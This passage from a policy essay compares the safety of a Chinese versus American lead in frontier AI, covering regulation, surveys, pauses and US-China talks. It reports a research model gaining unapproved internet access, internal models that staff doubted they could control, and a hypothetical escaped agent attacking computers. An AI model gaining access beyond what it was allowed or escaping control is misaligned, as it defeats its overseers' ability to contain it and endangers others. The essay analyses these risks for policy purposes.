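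Tsinghua scholars also disagree about what the risk is. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries and companies define AI risk in ways that favour themselves. In her view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. She accepts that technical safeguards are necessary, but thinks a single international framework is neither possible nor needed. An official who agreed with her might see an American warning about loss of control as an attempt to hold China back.

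Graylin and colleagues' findings from Shanghai also count against the optimists. Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with rules and rarely made loss of control a priority, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Local leaders answer for jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability, but not for AI accidents unless the accidents cause unrest.

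Several developers blamed American chip controls, saying that a company short of computing power skimps on testing. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, but it may be partly true, because thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power. If so, a Chinese company with enough chips to lead would test more. The leading American companies have far more computing power and do test more, but they have weakened their promises to pause.

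Commercial pressure might also be lower at some Chinese companies. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and is widely expected to receive state support. A company in that position can delay a release without threatening its finances, but whether it does so depends on what the state wants.

### Surveys of researchers and the public

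Opinion surveys don't help much in deciding whether Chinese or American developers would be more careful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent gave at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. These figures combine researchers from different countries, so they can't show whether Chinese and American researchers disagree.

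The Ipsos survey that Drexel and Kelley cite does compare the two countries, and Chinese respondents were far more positive about AI than Americans. But Ipsos asked the general public whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and people who like a translation app may still worry about an AI that nobody can switch off. The answers suggest that the Chinese public was putting less pressure on its government to restrain AI than the American public was, but Ipsos published them in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

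Neither survey targeted Chinese officials. Officials' answers would be hard to interpret anyway, since they might say what they thought their superiors wanted to hear.

### The American side in late 2026

The alternative to a Chinese lead is the current American lead, in which companies still race one another and no federal law covers catastrophic risks from frontier models. Some states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 is in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

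New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's revenue. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These laws deal with catastrophic risks more directly than China's registration tests do.

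The American government, like China's, can halt a leading AI developer. Parekh reports that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If a halt lasted for months, the Chinese government would probably face fewer legal challenges than the American one.

OpenAI has also stopped work voluntarily. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for about as long, but this only postponed the publication of a finished model, whereas OpenAI interrupted the development of new ones.

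| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before public launch | No general requirement | Registration with the CAC, mainly a test of content |
| Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | California now, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | None specific to frontier models |
| Independent audits | Illinois, from 2028 | Not required |
| Recent voluntary delay | OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days | Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for 11 days to two weeks |
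| Outside assessment of internal models | METR, at four companies | None known |

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which internal tests had shown were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

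The report is strong evidence that an American lead is not safe in itself. These companies were ahead of every Chinese developer, yet had built systems that their own staff doubted they could control. A Chinese developer with equally powerful models would face the same technical problem, probably with less safety research to draw on.

But the public learned of the problem while it was still confined to the companies. Employees talked to journalists, OpenAI published an account of its pause, and METR had examined internal models at both companies. Chinese engineers would take a greater risk by speaking out, and censors could suppress their reports. This openness is probably the clearest American advantage in preventing accidents, though it helps only if someone acts on the warnings.

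### How a change of leader could affect talks

Careful developers in either country could still suffer from an accident in the other, so the two governments have reason to cooperate. They held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results but identified risks that needed more work. He recalls that the two presidents' statement in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

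Talks moved faster in 2026. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked American computers, Beijing could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack and to help stop it. Chinese leaders would have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it.

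The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The two governments now use some of the same language about control of AI, but they have not said what either must do to maintain that control.

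People who took part in unofficial talks disagree about how far cooperation on loss of control can go. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss such cooperation with researchers, officials and companies. One of their proposals was to watch for early warning signs of loss of control, using methods from intelligence work. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they write much more about what they presented than about how Chinese participants responded.

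Graylin and colleagues came back from Shanghai less hopeful. They think Chinese regulators are unlikely to accept proposals about loss of control, and that joint work against hackers and people who want to make biological or chemical weapons has better prospects. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because they met different people. Xi's speech at the same conference and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks also suggest that loss of control is a more acceptable subject among China's top leaders than among the regulators' contacts.

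Experts agreed more on practical steps. Several Chinese participants told Graylin and colleagues, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety tests, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Another proposal was based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep naval encounters from escalating. China and the United States would agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be and how to report it, without having to trust each other or adopt the same laws. The new incident channel will need such definitions, especially for near misses.

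A Chinese lead would change what each side could offer in safety talks, which Anthropic thinks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Chinese participants in Shanghai most often asked for the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists, and they also wanted access to Taiwan's advanced chip factories. These concessions are valuable to China because it is short of chips. If a Chinese developer took the lead without them, the United States would have less to trade for safety commitments.

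The United States might also become less willing to accept limits. Amodei proposes that democracies slow down only by the length of their lead, so under his proposal they could not slow down at all once they had lost it. A joint pause would still be possible in principle. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the kind of pause Anthropic has discussed would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same verified conditions, which in practice means the United States and China. But a pause would keep the countries in their current positions, and a president who has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" would find it hard to accept second place. Chinese leaders may object to a pause now for the same reason.

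Either country would also want proof that the other was keeping its word. Sullivan points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and that the same model can be useful for both civilian and military work. Chinese participants in Shanghai already doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. American officials can at least test the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. If a Chinese company took the lead and kept its best models private, American officials would have to rely on inspections, which no agreement yet provides for.
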